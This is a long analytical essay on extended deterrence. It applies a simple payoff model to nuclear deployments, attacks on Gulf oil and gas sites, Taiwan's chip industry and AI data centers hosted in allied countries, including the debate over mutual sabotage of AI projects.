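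They searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known case of a state stationing nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, and found 23. They then used data from 1950 to 2000 to compare how often rivals attacked countries that did and did not host such weapons. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally were much less likely to be attacked, and nuclear-armed allies deterred attacks far better than non-nuclear allies did. Hosting the weapons made no detectable difference. They conclude in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, a summary for a general audience, that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe is particularly weak.

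"No detectable difference" is a weaker claim than "no difference", because attacks on countries with nuclear allies are rare. Suppose that 23 hosts kept the weapons for 20 years each and that rivals would otherwise have attacked 1% of protected countries each year. We would expect 4.6 attacks if the weapons had no effect and 2.3 if they halved the risk. But even if they had no effect, chance would produce two or fewer attacks about one time in six. Data of this size can rule out a very large effect but could easily miss a moderate one.

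Several of these deployments were also secret at the time, so they could not deter an attack. The Soviet Union hid its missiles in Cuba in 1962 until American spy planes found them. The United States came close to attacking the island because of the discovery, and only promised not to invade as part of the deal that removed the missiles.

The finding still makes sense for a simpler reason. The United States can already strike Russia from its own territory or from submarines, so a bomb in a Belgian bunker adds little military capability. If a rival already believes the United States will defend its ally, the bomb also does little to strengthen that belief. The weapons usually arrived alongside large garrisons, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. It does suggest that putting valuable assets on an ally's soil doesn't automatically make the ally safer.

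### Abqaiq, September 2019

Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant removes dangerous gas from crude oil and makes the oil stable enough to ship. On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq and the Khurais oilfield, 150 miles away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*, the attack stopped 5.7 million barrels a day of production, over half of Saudi output and about 5% of world supply. Krane and Finley (2019) note in *The US Response to Attacks on Persian Gulf Oil Infrastructure* that it was the largest outage by volume in the history of the oil industry. The price of oil jumped from $60 to $69 a barrel. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms, claimed responsibility. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied it.

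President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded" and waiting to hear from the Saudis. He then said that the attack had been on Saudi Arabia and not on the United States. Over the following weeks his administration tightened sanctions on Iran, reportedly carried out a cyberattack against it, and sent air defenses and up to about 3,000 more troops to Saudi Arabia, but it did not launch any airstrikes.

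Some analysts thought this was a serious mistake. The Critical Threats Project's *Attribution, Intent, and Response in the Abqaiq Attack* (2019) argued that the United States had a vital interest in Gulf oil even though it imported little of it. Oil has a world price, so Americans pay more when Saudi oil is off the market, and a long outage could devastate allies that depend on it. The paper also warned that leaving the attack unanswered would set a precedent. Two days after the attack, the Washington Institute's *A Credibility Test for U.S.-Saudi Defense Relations and Iran Deterrence* called for military or diplomatic consequences.

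The analysts were right about the economic interest, but Washington could easily stay out because no American had died, the plant belonged to the Saudi state, and the United States had no defense treaty with Saudi Arabia. The losses were also brief. Middle East Online's *‘Locked and loaded,’ US still reluctant to directly challenge Iran* reported that, three days after the attack, Saudi officials promised to restore full output by the end of the month and the oil price fell 6% from its high the day before. Bombing Iran could not have restored the oil any sooner and might have put the rest of the Gulf's plants at risk.

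The Saudis did not want a war either, and a patron is unlikely to be more eager than a plant's owner to retaliate for an attack on it. *Saudis opt for words not weapons* (Butt, 2019) described a surprisingly restrained official reaction, with no emergency cabinet meeting and no immediate call for retaliation.

The other clashes between Iran and the first Trump administration make a useful comparison.

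| Date | Attack | American deaths | American military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance drone worth over $100 million | 0 | Trump prepared air strikes, then called them off |
| September 2019 | Drones and missiles hit Abqaiq and Khurais | 0 | No air strikes |
| December 2019 | Rockets from an Iran-backed militia hit a base near Kirkuk, Iraq | 1 | Bombed the militia, then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
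| January 2020 | Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq | 0, but more than 100 brain injuries | No air strikes |

Trump said he cancelled the June strikes because killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Six months later, the death of one contractor brought a much stronger response than the largest oil outage on record. Four incidents can't establish a rule, and a crowd had also stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad before the strike on Soleimani. But Iran seems to have made the same distinction between killing people and destroying equipment. It warned the Iraqi government before the January missile attack, which gave the Americans time to take shelter.

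### When the flag mattered

An attack on a tripwire can trigger retaliation without killing anyone. In 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the United States registered 11 Kuwaiti oil tankers as American ships so that its navy could escort them. On 15 October an Iranian missile hit the *Sungari*, a tanker in Kuwaiti waters that had an American owner but flew the Liberian flag. The United States did not retaliate. The next day another missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, one of the re-registered Kuwaiti tankers, and wounded 18 people, including its American captain. Three days later American destroyers shelled two Iranian oil platforms.

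The difference between the ships fits the idea that a flag commits a government more than ownership does. The Americans may also have responded because the attack on the *Sea Isle City* injured people and was the second in two days. Their response was limited, and they warned the crews to leave the platforms before opening fire. Iran went on laying mines, one of which nearly sank an American frigate the following April.

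The United States has also fought a large war over Gulf oil that was not American. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Washington sent about half a million troops to the region and drove the Iraqis out. Iraq had taken a whole country and its oilfields, and its troops were on the Saudi border. The United States could reverse that loss by fighting, which it could not do after the attack on Abqaiq.

### Qatar's two attacks in 2025

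Qatar has a large American garrison and one of the world's most valuable energy complexes. Al Udeid Air Base, outside Doha, is the forward headquarters of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and about 10,000 troops normally serve there. Two countries attacked Qatar within three months, although by Schelling's logic it should have been one of the safest places in the region.

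On 23 June 2025, less than 48 hours after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid. The New Arab's *Why Gulf states could be key to a lasting Iran-Israel ceasefire* (2025) called the attack face-saving and reported that Qatar's air defenses intercepted 14 missiles, one hit a building near the base, and nobody was hurt. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one had hit the base, and satellite images showed that it had destroyed a dome housing communications equipment. Iran had warned of the attack, and the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire with Israel within hours.

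The base did not deter this attack, since without the base Iran would have had no reason to fire at Qatar. But the soldiers' presence seems to have influenced how Iran attacked. Iran needed a visible answer to the American bombing and chose one that was unlikely to kill Americans.

Israel's attack on 9 September, by contrast, did not endanger the troops at Al Udeid, much as the rival in the earlier example takes a border town without touching the battalion in its barracks. Israeli aircraft struck a building in Doha, some 30 kilometers from the base, where Hamas leaders were meeting, and killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. Israel was also one of Washington's closest partners, and Washington was not going to bomb it. The White House called the strike an "unfortunate incident" and assured Qatar that it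 would not happen again.

The other Gulf governments noticed, and eight days later Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan. Qatar suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas. Because Washington needed that mediation, suspending it gave Qatar a bargaining position that the base alone had not.

### The American security order

On 29 September 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologized to Qatar by telephone, and Trump signed an executive order guaranteeing the country's security. The order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (White House), was published a week later as Executive Order 14353 (Federal Register, 2025). It says the United States will regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including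 military ones if necessary. It also requires joint planning with Qatar for a rapid response.

Unlike the North Atlantic Treaty, the order explicitly mentions infrastructure, so it clearly covers an attack on a gas plant that kills nobody. It also omits the treaty's phrase "as it deems necessary", but its word "appropriate" gives a president almost as much discretion.

The legal basis is much weaker. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* points out that earlier American commitments of this breadth were Senate-approved treaties. The order requires nothing of Qatar in return and omits the usual reference to constitutional processes. In 1969 the Senate resolved that only a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses could create such a commitment. The order's closing provisions also state that it creates no legally enforceable right against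 the United States.

The Qatar order might still bind the United States internationally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public declaration that it would stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, because France had intended to be bound. Just Security suggests that the repeated "shall" in the order could indicate the same intention. On a narrower reading, the order only instructs the president's own officials and promises nothing to Qatar. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the guarantee is unprecedented for an Arab country but that the next president could easily reverse it. A president who wants to keep the Al Udeid base has a practical reason to leave the guarantee in place, so the base may do more than the order's legal form to preserve it.

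The order was tested five months later, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran fired on Al Udeid and other targets across the Gulf. On 18 March Israel struck Iran's South Pars gas field, and within hours Iranian missiles hit Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which produces about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Iran attacked the complex again early the next day. The two attacks affected plants that make 17% of Qatar's gas exports, The Irish Times (2026) reported. QatarEnergy's chief executive said repairs could take three to five years, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

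Trump threatened to "massively blow up the entirety" of South Pars if Iran attacked Qatar's gas plants again. He denied having known about the Israeli strike, although The National (2026) cited an Axios report that he and Netanyahu had coordinated it. Argus Media's *Trump threatens South Pars as Qatar LNG plant hit again* (2026) does not make clear whether the second attack on Ras Laffan came before or after his threat, so the timing doesn't show whether Iran ignored him.

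A tripwire adds little deterrence in such a war. The patron was already bombing Iran, so *p* in George's inequality was close to 1 whatever Iran did to Qatar. The patron could still threaten to do worse, as Trump did, but Iran could threaten the patron's friends in return by targeting the gas complex.

American business interests did not protect the plants. Iran publicly listed five energy sites in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as "direct and legitimate targets", and at least four of them are joint ventures with American companies, including ExxonMobil, Dow and Occidental. The British navy's maritime trade office, however, found no consistent link between attacks on ships and Western ownership, and thought Iran wanted to disrupt shipping in general.

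Gulf governments have disagreed about what to conclude from this. A Qatari spokesman quoted in Mills, Choukeir and Abdallah's *Qatar Wants to Bolster Security Partnership with US After Iran’s Strikes* (2026) admitted on 10 March that deterrents fail when events spiral out of control, but said this was a reason to strengthen them. Semafor's *Gulf’s US security ties an increasing liability* (2026) argued the opposite a few days later, saying that Iran was attacking Gulf states because of their American bases and weapons deals. By September, Qatar and the UAE were both looking for additional protection, according to Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026).

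### Taiwan's silicon shield

China regards Taiwan as its own territory, and the island has no American garrison or defense treaty. The most ambitious claim made for an economic asset is that Taiwan's electronics industry protects it. The journalist Craig Addison made this argument in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, which popularized the term. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around nine in ten of the world's most advanced processors, including those for American AI companies.

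According to this argument, a war that stopped Taiwanese chip production would hurt China, because its own factories need the chips. This raises *C*, the cost of the attack to the rival in George's inequality. The United States also needs the chips, which gives it an extra reason to defend Taiwan and so raises *p*. Unlike the oil lost at Abqaiq, the chips have no spare supplier, and a new factory takes years to build, equip and bring up to standard. The unanswered attack on Abqaiq is therefore weak evidence about how Washington would react to a threat to TSMC.

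Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips that TSMC makes. This weakens the first half of the argument, because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories whose best products it can't buy. Meanwhile the AI boom has strengthened the second half by making the factories more important to the United States. If Chinese leaders came to see AI as a race, they might even gain from a war that stopped production for everyone, because it would hurt the country in the lead most.

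Critics also object that the factories could attract an invasion as well as deter one. If China controlled them, it could cut off its rivals' chip supply and catch up in the technology where it lags most. But China would find them difficult to run, because they depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and constant help from foreign suppliers, as well as on thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

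More basically, chips may not matter much to China's decision whether to invade. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and Mao fought over its outlying islands in the 1950s. If Beijing values reunification highly for its own sake, the factories affect that decision only slightly.

### Threatening to break the nest

In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that Taiwan and the United States should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. The threat is meant to convince China's leaders that a successful invasion would leave them worse off than they are now. An automatic mechanism could carry out the threat, so that nobody would have to make the decision during a war, and the United States could evacuate the most skilled engineers.

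The proposal reduces the rival's gain *G* instead of raising the chance of a response *p*. Unlike nearly all other theory of extended deterrence, it does not require Beijing to believe that Americans would fight for Taiwan. In the earlier model without a tripwire, *G* is 30, *p* is 0.20 and the rival's expected payoff from attacking is +10. If losing the chips would cut the gain to 15, the payoff becomes 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 70 = −2, and the rival holds back even though the patron is no more likely to fight.

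But the patron's stake may depend on the factories too. If their destruction gave the United States less reason to rescue Taiwan, and *p* fell to 0.15, the rival's payoff would be 0.85 × 15 − 0.15 × 70 = +2.25, so it would attack after all. The threat deters only if losing the chips does more to reduce the rival's gain than to weaken the patron's will to fight.

The threat to destroy the factories also has to be believable. Carrying it out after an invasion would ruin the livelihoods of the people the patron had promised to protect, and a government negotiating its surrender would have every reason to spare the factories. The proposal therefore needs an automatic mechanism, but accident or sabotage could set it off in peacetime and destroy the country's largest company.

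The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying Taiwan's chip factories would favor China, because Taiwan's own military needs advanced chips for its missiles. It argues instead for an embargo, which would deny China the chips while leaving the factories intact. Taiwanese officials also rejected destroying the factories. When an American congressman raised the idea in 2023, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

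### Moving the factories

Washington has pressed Taiwan to build chips in the United States. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and it expects the site to eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called for an even split of production between the two countries. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her government had never agreed to such a split and would not.

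A trade deal in January 2026 cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng said this was impossible because the industry depends on a network of suppliers that took decades to develop.

Opponents in Taiwan fear that each factory abroad weakens Taiwan's protection, because the United States would have less reason to fight if it made its own chips. Taiwan's government has required TSMC to keep its newest processes at home for this reason among others. Lutnick argued instead that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it depended on the island's chips, because it could not get them out during a war.

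Both effects are plausible, and in the model they change the chance of a response in opposite directions. Production in Arizona lowers the patron's stake *V*, but it also lowers the cost *C* of a war that would cut off Taiwan's supply. If the two fall by the same amount, the chance of a response does not change. *V* probably falls more slowly than Taiwanese critics fear, since even the full Arizona plan would leave most of the advanced capacity on the island. The cost of losing that capacity would still be enormous, which gives the United States reason to deter a war but also to hesitate before joining one.

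## What hosted AI compute adds: higher stakes and a more attractive target

Companies are building some of the largest new AI data centers in countries that depend on American protection and lie within range of a hostile neighbor's missiles. The host countries have hoped that the data centers will give the United States a reason to defend them, as Taiwan's AI chip factories are supposed to do for Taiwan. Critics answer that a data center mainly gives the neighbor another target.

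### Compute as insurance

The Gulf monarchies have pursued this idea most deliberately. When President Trump visited in May 2025, American technology companies announced a series of deals there. The largest was for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would build with American partners. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, includes OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the campus could eventually hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's best chips, when the world's largest cluster at the time had about 200,000. An unnamed American official said that the most powerful site for training AI in 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the United States.

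In February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran, Semafor described the hope behind these deals as being that if Gulf states became critical partners of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Washington would have to care about their security too. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Semafor considered the argument untested, and thought Qatar and Saudi Arabia had won their 2025 security agreements with Washington more through old-fashioned lobbying than investment.

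Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by CSIS and also written just before the war, describes how the insurance might work. American AI companies need electricity, capital and quick permits, which the Gulf has in abundance, while the Gulf needs American chips and models. Yacoubian and Zabin expected the two sides to become dependent on each other, and compute to bind Washington to the region as oil once did, even though official strategy was to give the Middle East less attention. In the earlier model, this dependence would raise *V*, the patron's stake in the host.

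The comparison with oil has two weaknesses. First, oil can only be extracted where it is found, but a company can build its next data center anywhere with enough power, so a patron may depend less on the Gulf just as the Gulf becomes more dangerous. Second, the United States did not respond with air strikes when the oil facility at Abqaiq was attacked in 2019. Yacoubian and Zabin themselves cite that attack as a warning that compute will be exposed in the same way.

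For the United States, depending on compute hosted abroad carries a risk of entrapment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that training clusters could become concentrated abroad, as chipmaking is in Taiwan, and that the United States would then take on new security commitments to defend them. A Gulf ruler would see those commitments as the purpose of the deal.

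Kody McKinley, a former special operations soldier, argued in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) that American-backed data centers were taking over the quiet signaling that military bases used to do as the United States reduced its troops in the Middle East. McKinley's main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, which came with a board seat and pushed G42 to give up its ties with the Chinese company Huawei. The deal is good evidence of American influence over the host but little evidence of influence over Iran, which has no reason to care who audits the servers. McKinley also wants contracts that automatically cut a partner's computing power if it breaks the rules. That makes sense as a control on technology, but Schelling recommended commitments that are hard to back out of, and the patron could switch this one off remotely.

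The United States remained interested in Gulf compute after war came. On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which gave it nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the AI deals had not bound the United States to the Gulf's defense, and that the Gulf was instead dealing with the fallout of a war that Washington had led. That is a fair description, but the war was not quite a test of the protection the hosts had wanted, which was against an unprovoked attack. Iran attacked them in response to American and Israeli strikes.

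### An easy building to hit

As a tripwire, hosted compute shares two weaknesses with the Gulf's oil and gas plants. Few of the patron's citizens work on the site, and an attack on a company's property does not commit the patron's government to respond the way an attack on its navy would.

In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published during the war, intelligence specialist Emily Harding urged Washington to declare that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. Such a declaration would be unnecessary if rivals already assumed this. Harding also wanted it to leave open which companies it covered, to preserve the government's freedom of action, but a tripwire deters by limiting that freedom.

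Data centers are hard to protect. In Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out that they are large, fixed and costly, and that they rely on local power, water and data lines, which an attacker can also hit. AI data centers are more vulnerable because they need more cooling. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, and it turns nearly all of that into heat. If the cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes, so an attacker doesn't need to reach them. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

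Attacking is also cheap. A long-range drone like Iran's Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a hundred might cost a few million. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Drones also make attacks harder to attribute, because a rival can let a militia claim responsibility, as the Houthis did after Abqaiq, and leave the patron unsure whom to punish.

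Joseph Farsakh reports in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that some Gulf advisers have begun to ask whether alignment with Washington bought security or "paint[ed] a target". Farsakh argues that Iran hit the UAE, which had worked most closely with the United States and Israel, harder than it hit Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had hedged. The comparison is loose because the UAE lies just across a narrow stretch of water from Iran, and hedging did not protect Qatar's gas plants. Alignment also included much more than data centers, so the comparison cannot show how much hosting compute added.

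### Adding the prize to the model

The earlier model can include both effects. An asset adds *S* to the patron's price for ignoring an attack, as a garrison does. It also adds a new term, *g*, to the rival's gain. The rival attacks if

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *g*) − *pL* > 0

where *p* = (*V* + *S*)/100, as before. The other values also stay the same: the patron's stake *V* is 20, the host is worth *G* = 30 to the rival, and a war would cost the rival *L* = 70. All of these numbers are illustrative.

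| What stands in the host | *S* | *g* | *p* | Rival's expected payoff from attacking the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | +10 |
| Garrison | 15 | 0 | 0.35 | −5 |
| Data center, small prize | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | −1.75 |
| Data center, large prize | 15 | 25 | 0.35 | +11.25 |

In the last row, the rival has a 65% chance of gaining 55 and a 35% chance of losing 70, so its expected payoff is 35.75 − 24.5 = +11.25. The data center makes a response almost twice as likely, but an attack is still slightly more attractive than it would be with no asset there.

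Once *g* passes about 7.7, the rival expects to gain by attacking, so the tripwire no longer deters it. Between 7.7 and about 23, the rival attacks but expects to gain less than it would from attacking a host with no data center. Above 23, the host would have been safer without the data center.

The same equation shows how much more the patron would have to care in order to make up for a given prize.

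| *S* | *p* | Largest *g* the tripwire can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 27.3 |

To offset a prize of 25, *S* has to reach 24. The main question is therefore whether *S* or *g* grows faster as a site gets bigger. Adding a second building full of chips roughly doubles what the rival can destroy, but adds only a few dozen people and no flag. The survey evidence suggests that the public reacts much more to deaths than to destroyed equipment, so *g* probably grows faster. Adding soldiers to a garrison, by contrast, makes an attack harder for the patron to ignore without making it much more rewarding for the rival.

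Two things could shift the balance back. First, a site that the patron can save by fighting also adds to *V*, which has the same effect on *p* as adding to *S*. Second, the prize has so far been small. Before the rule change in July 2026, the only large approval for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, covered enough chips to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country, and only a first batch had reached G42. A 100-megawatt site is 2% of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. If these plans go ahead, the hosts' safety will depend on the ratio between *S* and *g* at a scale nobody has yet observed.

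### A strike on the site alone

The rival can fire at just the data center instead of invading, which gains it only *g* but also risks a milder response. Suppose that *g* is 25 and that the patron's retaliation, if it comes, would lower the rival's payoff by 30.

| Where the site is | *p* | Rival's expected payoff from striking it |
|---|---|---|
| On the host's territory | 0.35 | +5.75 |
| On the patron's own territory | 0.90 | −24.5 |

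The same building with the same chips is worth attacking abroad but not at home. The 0.90 figure reflects Schelling's point that nobody doubts a country will defend its own soil.

The figure of 0.35 is more doubtful. It may be too high, because it includes 20 points for the patron's stake in the host, and a strike on one building does not threaten the host's independence. If only *S* counts, *p* falls to 0.15 and the payoff rises to +16.75. But 0.35 may also be too low, because a few nights of retaliatory air strikes would cost the patron much less than a war. If that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, an *S* of 15 alone makes a response 50% likely. This is above the rival's break-even point of about 45%, so the rival would expect to lose by striking.

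Harding's proposed declaration also says that the United States should meet the first test "with decisive force". If that raised the cost of retaliation from 30 to 70, the attacker's payoff at *p* = 0.35 would fall to −8.25. But a government finds it harder to carry out a threat of massive retaliation for a damaged building than one of proportionate retaliation, so *p* would probably fall as the threat became harsher.

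What the prize is worth depends on what the rival wants.

### When the rival wants the host's territory

Vogt and Kollars think data centers could affect a rival's invasion plan even if they are only a bonus to conquering the host. Taiwan is building data center hubs in the south, while most analysts expect an invasion to focus on the major ports and the area around Taipei. China might launch a separate operation to seize the hubs intact. They also think Russia might attack or seize sites in the Nordic countries during a larger war with NATO. Google, for example, is building an 840-megawatt campus in Norway.

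Captured compute would be more useful to China than a captured chip factory, which would be hard to run without foreign suppliers. A rack of chips needs only power and cooling, and China could run its own models on it or ship many of the chips home. A large captured cluster would fill a shortage created by American export controls. The patron could try to disable the chips before China captured them, but that would raise a smaller version of the problems with threatening to destroy Taiwan's factories.

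Still, hosted compute has the best chance of deterring in this situation. A government willing to fight a major war for territory usually wants the territory far more than the chips, so *g* is small next to *G*. An invader also has to occupy the site or cut it off, which is hard to pass off as an accident. The patron could recover the site by winning the war, as the United States recovered Kuwait's oilfields in 1991, so the data center adds to *V* as well as to *S*.

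### When the rival wants leverage over the patron

A rival with no interest in the host may still threaten a valuable building there because it belongs to the patron's companies. The rival may want the patron to stop bombing it, lift sanctions or accept a ceasefire. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations described Iran's message as being that conflict with it is expensive and "there are any number of ways we can raise the costs".

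On 3 April 2026 the Iranian general Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video showing satellite images of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which Small Wars Journal (2026) valued at $30 billion. The video implied that Iran could find the site, with a caption to the effect that nothing stays hidden. Zolfaghari threatened to strike the campus if Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iran's power plants and desalination facilities. Iran was using the threat to an American-backed asset to deter the United States.

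The rival can hold the data center hostage. Suppose the patron values bombing the power plants at 10 and keeping the data center at 15. Bombing is worthwhile only if the patron thinks there is less than a two-in-three chance that the rival will carry out its threat and destroy the data center. If the patron values the data center at 40, the chance has to be below one in four. The more the patron values the site, the more easily the rival can restrain it.

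In Cook's insurance argument, the patron defends the host because it values what it has built there, but that value also makes the site attractive to a rival that wants leverage. For this rival, *S* and *g* rise together. Soldiers can be hostages too, but killing a few can set off anger that the rival cannot control. Damage to equipment is easier to inflict in stages. A rival can hit a transformer, wait for a response and then decide whether to hit the cooling plant, which is a new form of the slicing problem described earlier.

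The rival can also put pressure on investors without persuading the patron's government of anything. A Just Security analysis modeled the finances of a UAE data center under wartime conditions, assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs apart from the computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. Those modest changes pushed its likely returns below those of building in the United States. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* agrees that Iran wanted to make global investors nervous, but argues that this did not work because the Gulf's underlying advantages had not changed. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead. That is a weak test, though, because investors had already agreed to the project, and where companies put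 the sites they have not yet announced will be a better one.

### When the rival wants to stop the AI project

Some rivals might destroy a data center because of what the patron could build with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. A country that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others. The paper therefore predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far, and that each government, knowing this, will hold back. It calls the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

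MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney lists the possible actions in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage of power and data lines and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear attacks. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that this dynamic slows AI development, assuming the United States is in the lead and China is the saboteur. The estimate is the product of rough personal probabilities for three claims. The first is that China believes American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70%), the second is that it then acts strongly enough to delay the American effort by at least six months (60%), and the third is that Washington backs down in response instead of risking a world war (60%).

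Critics have disputed every part of this chain. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a lead in AI would bring smaller military advantages than people assume, which weakens the motive to strike first. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that China could keep up by stealing American models and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate in any case. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that outsiders would struggle to tell how close a project is to superintelligence. Because AI systems improve gradually, a rival may never see a signal to act as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, concludes that the proposal as written is unlikely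 to work or to be stable.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race to superintelligence creates the urge to sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that the choice is whether to manage it. Delaney also notes that vague red lines can deter. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft.

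Another dispute is about which kind of sabotage states would use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether leaders would go that far, since destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AI that matches humans at most tasks.

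Missile strikes on AI compute might not achieve much. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models such strikes quantitatively and finds that destroying even 90% of a country's AI chips has little effect on its timeline to superintelligence, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before and the government can give the surviving chips to its leading company. Also striking chip factories causes a longer delay, but no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. An attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites. The model depends on forecasts of chip supply and software progress that could easily be wrong, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that compute is replaceable while the industry is growing this fast.

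### Whether foreign soil lowers the threshold

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to build data centers far from cities, so that a rival could destroy one without killing many people and starting a war. Schelling gave the opposite advice about Berlin, where he wanted an attack to kill people so that the patron could not let it pass. A remote, thinly staffed campus in an allied desert would suit the goal of avoiding war, but it would be a poor tripwire because an attack on it would kill few people.

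Delaney expects missile strikes on American soil to provoke fierce retaliation, and Vogt and Kollars think that home territory protects a site from all but the most aggressive attacks. With the illustrative numbers used above, striking the foreign site is worthwhile for a rival once the prize exceeds about 16, while striking the home site is worthwhile only above 270. One objection, published in War on the Rocks, is that data centers can no longer rely on distance for safety because precise weapons reach so far. Those weapons do make a rival able to hit distant sites, but the gap between 16 and 270 reflects its willingness to strike them.

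A strike on a site abroad is also less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack on the United States. China's long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Delaney notes that the United States could not tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one while the missile was in flight. China could reach a site in the Gulf or Southeast Asia with shorter-range weapons, on a path that clearly did not lead to an American city. Some of those missiles can carry nuclear warheads too, so some ambiguity would remain.

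Other considerations make a hosted site a less attractive target. A strike on one attacks two countries at once, and the host may matter to the rival. China is one of the largest trading partners of both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and if it bombed Abu Dhabi it would lose a relationship it has spent decades building. Some Chinese customers might also be using the machines that a strike would destroy, because the July 2026 rule removed the licenses that limited their remote access to chips in the UAE.

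China would also have less violent options against a data center in a third country than against one in Texas. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia, where Chinese and American companies are both building data centers in the state of Johor. In a regional war, they expect Beijing to press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access to the data centers. If a host government can cut off the power or take control of the chips, a rival could stop the project by pressuring that government instead of attacking.

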